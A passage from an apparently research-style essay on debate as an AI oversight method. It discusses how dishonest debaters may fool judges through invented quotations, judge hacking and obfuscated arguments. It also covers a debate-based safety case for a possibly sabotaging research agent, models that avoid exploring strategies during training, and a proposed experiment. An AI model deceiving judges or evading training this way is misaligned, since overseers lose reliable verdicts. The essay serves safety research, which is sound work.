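The the short length of the training runs is a weaker objection. In the DeepMind run that tested this, both debaters had stopped improving consistently before the halfway point. But the set-up may partly explain that plateau. The team used one set of weights for both roles, and says the roles may have interfered with each other's learning. It also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the usual value to keep training stable. A critic with its own weights might have kept finding new tactics.

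The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. Elasky and colleagues say their results on code and puzzles are not evidence about fuzzier domains. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one where no objective answer exists.

Mathematics also made the DeepMind judge's job harder in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right rather than whether the reasoning was. A flawed solution can end with the right number, so even after the critic exposed a bad step, the judge still had to work out the correct answer. A debate about whether each step is valid might favour the honest side more.

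Experiments with prompted models probably understate how often a practised liar would win a debate. It is much less clear whether the final model would be more dishonest than the training runs suggest.

### The case that they do not

In real debate training, the honest side would practise too. Khan and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy correlated strongly with the debaters' overall strength, while stronger consultants made the judge less accurate. They call this weak evidence that the best possible play would bring out the truth. Some experiments have also handicapped the honest side. Arcadia Alignment turned off its debaters' private reasoning to save money, so a critic would often announce and withdraw several flaws before reaching a real one, which gave the judge good reason to distrust it. Critics that could reason privately first would avoid this problem.

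But debaters who get equal practice don't necessarily improve equally. When the DeepMind team rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, the critic improved only slowly. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from optimising the critic. Practice also can't help a debater much against an obfuscated argument if no debater of the same ability could find the flaw.

The opponent's training objective also matters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a responder, whose role is like the critic's, that tries to minimise its worst-case losses. However many rounds there are, the responder could lose them all, because the judge might accept every proposal whatever the responder said. Every strategy therefore has the same worst case, including saying nothing useful. A better standard is regret, which measures how much worse a debater did than it could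 have done. The paper gives an example in which debate produces many mistakes if both debaters minimise their worst-case losses, but few if they minimise regret. Current training runs avoid this particular problem because they maximise average reward, but the result shows that training an opponent well does not guarantee that it will be useful.

Another objection is that experiments force models to lie. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters choose their answers, so a debater whose lies keep losing can switch to the truth. The DeepMind proposers did this even when their prompts told them to give a wrong answer. This is a strong reason not to infer the danger directly from debates with assigned sides. But letting debaters choose their answers protects honesty only on questions where the truth wins more often than the best available lie, and experiments with weak liars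 can't show which questions those are. A critic also can't win truthfully against a correct solution.

A lying critic may not matter if the proposer still learns to give correct answers. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible. If the critic has an unfair advantage, the proposer only has to write a more convincing solution.

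This works only if the critic's habits stay in the critic, but self-play uses the same weights for both roles. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because a model that learns to cheat on one task may become less trustworthy on others. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) cites evidence that some systems that learned bad behaviour in coding later acted dishonestly in unrelated settings. The DeepMind team leaves to future work the question of how debate training affects deception outside the debate. Its accuracy figures cover only final answers, so they count a correct answer with a misleading explanation as a success.

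Very weak judges can make liars look more dangerous than they are. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher who worked on *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* said that the model judge in some earlier consultancy experiments had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Experiments with such a judge mostly measure how gullible it is. The DeepMind critic's invented quotations likewise come from runs in which the team had deliberately weakened the judge. Developers could use better judges. Anthropic's design (2023) included extensive training for the judge on questions whose answers the experimenters knew, whereas the judges in the 2026 training runs never changed.

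A better judge would stop the crudest tricks, but debaters might still learn to exploit it. Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it. In every set-up they tried, a model that trained alone against the judge learned to exploit it. Debate is meant for the kinds of question where people don't already know the answers, and training the judge would help less with those.

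Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate may be rare in practice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes them as a major obstacle to proving that a debate protocol works. But a proof has to cover every possible argument, so a single counterexample is enough to defeat it, however rarely a model would produce one. No debate between language models has clearly contained such an argument. This is only partly reassuring, because training would make these arguments more common if they won, and nobody has yet run a long training experiment with a format that allows them.

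### What a safety case would require

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. Their imagined system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it. The agent works in a sealed datacentre for about 12 hours, sends out something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The argument makes four claims:

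1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low during use, because the company keeps training it by debate.
4. A small number of errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Claim 1 requires an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do noticeably better with any other strategy. Evidence that training has levelled off shows only a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help but a very different strategy might still win more.

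Claim 2 depends partly on the judge. People are too slow to judge every training debate, so a model would imitate their judgements. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but systematic ones will not, so the developer has to show that the systematic mistakes of both the people and the model are small. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing human verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, though they admit that the results may not carry over to other fields and that nobody knows how small the errors need to be.

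Claim 1 fails if a debater could win noticeably more by using an undiscovered strategy, because training has then not reached a global equilibrium and the promised error rate no longer applies. More training might not fix this. If the strategy works by fooling the judge, the best possible play is dishonest, and claim 2 fails as well. An obfuscated argument would also make claim 2 fail, because the debate would no longer reach the same verdict as a complete examination of every argument. The agent might find the strategy only during use, because the company keeps training it then.

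In the final check on each paper, a version of the model debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If the judge made random errors and wrongly approved a false paper in 10% of debates, the paper would pass five debates only once in 100,000 attempts. But if the paper relied on an exploit that always fooled the judge, it would pass all five every time.

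A model might also avoid exploring certain strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. Buhl and colleagues don't think their sketch can yet support a strong safety argument. They call for experiments to test whether training reliably reaches an equilibrium and whether obfuscated arguments emerge.

### An experiment that would measure the gap

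A direct test would turn one model into three dishonest debaters. The first would get only instructions to defend a false answer or attack a correct one. The second would write 20 candidate speeches and use the one the judge scored highest. Researchers would train the third on the verdicts from many debates in which it argued the dishonest side. All three would then debate the same new questions about stories, mathematics and physics, whose answers the researchers know.

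Each liar would debate two honest opponents, one that never changes and one that trains alongside the trained liar. Debates against the fixed opponent would show what the liar can learn, and debates against the other would show how much of that still works once the opponent has learned to respond. Any debater may learn to beat an opponent that never changes, so the researchers should also train an honest debater for equally long against a fixed liar. If the liar gains more from practice than the honest debater does, lying has an advantage that appears with training.

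The debates would need at least three judges, from one as weak as Llama 3.1 8B to the strongest model available. Researchers should also test each trick on a judge that played no part in training and on a sample of people, to see whether it works more widely. Three liars, two opponents and three judges make 18 combinations. With 1,000 debates in each, a strategy that appears in 0.3% of speeches would have about a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and the margin of error on each win rate would be about three percentage points. Every training run should be repeated several times, since a single run may find a strategy by luck.

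They should also decide how to count strategies before reading any transcripts:

- **Invented quotations:** a program looks for words that do not appear in the source.
- **Misleading quotations:** two readers who have the full source decide whether the context changes the meaning.
- **Obfuscated arguments:** the opponent learns that the argument contains a false step and tries to name it. An argument counts only if a strong opponent with plenty of time does no better than guessing.
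- **Judge hacking:** an editor removes the emphasis, padding and claims of authority but keeps the reasoning, and the judge decides again. A changed verdict counts, after allowing for how often the judge changes its mind about identical text.

A list made in advance can't include strategies that nobody has thought of. People reading the transcripts could therefore find and define new strategies in one half, then count them in the other. They should not know which debater wrote which speech. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice for testing defences against human misuse. It recommends keeping the attacking team separate from the people who built the defences, so that the two don't share blind spots, and giving the attackers extra advantages because a real attacker may try harder. In a debate experiment, one such advantage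 could be telling the dishonest debater exactly how the judge works.

These experiments measure how often a liar wins. To measure the dishonesty of the final model, the researchers would have to repeat the training without assigning answers, then test the model's answers and explanations on new tasks outside debate. To study the worst case, they could look for questions on which the liar almost always wins, instead of averaging over all questions. They could also freeze the proposer and keep training the critic, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. If the proposer's reward then fell sharply, that would show that the earlier training had not found the proposer's best opponent.

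| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| The trained liar wins no more often than the prompted one and uses the same strategies | Prompted debates are a fair guide for this model and amount of training |
| The selected and trained liars do equally well, and both beat the prompted one | Prompted debates understate the danger, but best-of-N sampling is a cheap way to measure it |
| The trained liar does best, using strategies that the others never used | Only training reveals the danger, and current experiments understate it |
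| The trained liar's advantage disappears against the opponent that trains with it | Debate is working as its designers hoped |
| The advantage remains only with weak judges | Developers should improve the judge before changing the rules |
| The advantage remains with every judge, and opponents can't find the flaws | Obfuscated arguments are a practical problem, and ordinary debate is not enough |
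| Liars win more often, but a model that chooses its own answers stays honest | Verdicts are unreliable, but the trained model may still be safe to use |

The more reassuring results would hold only for the amount of training the researchers had tried. A strategy that becomes common only after 10,000 steps can look the same at 1,000 steps as one that doesn't exist, so the researchers would need to run at least one condition much longer than the others.
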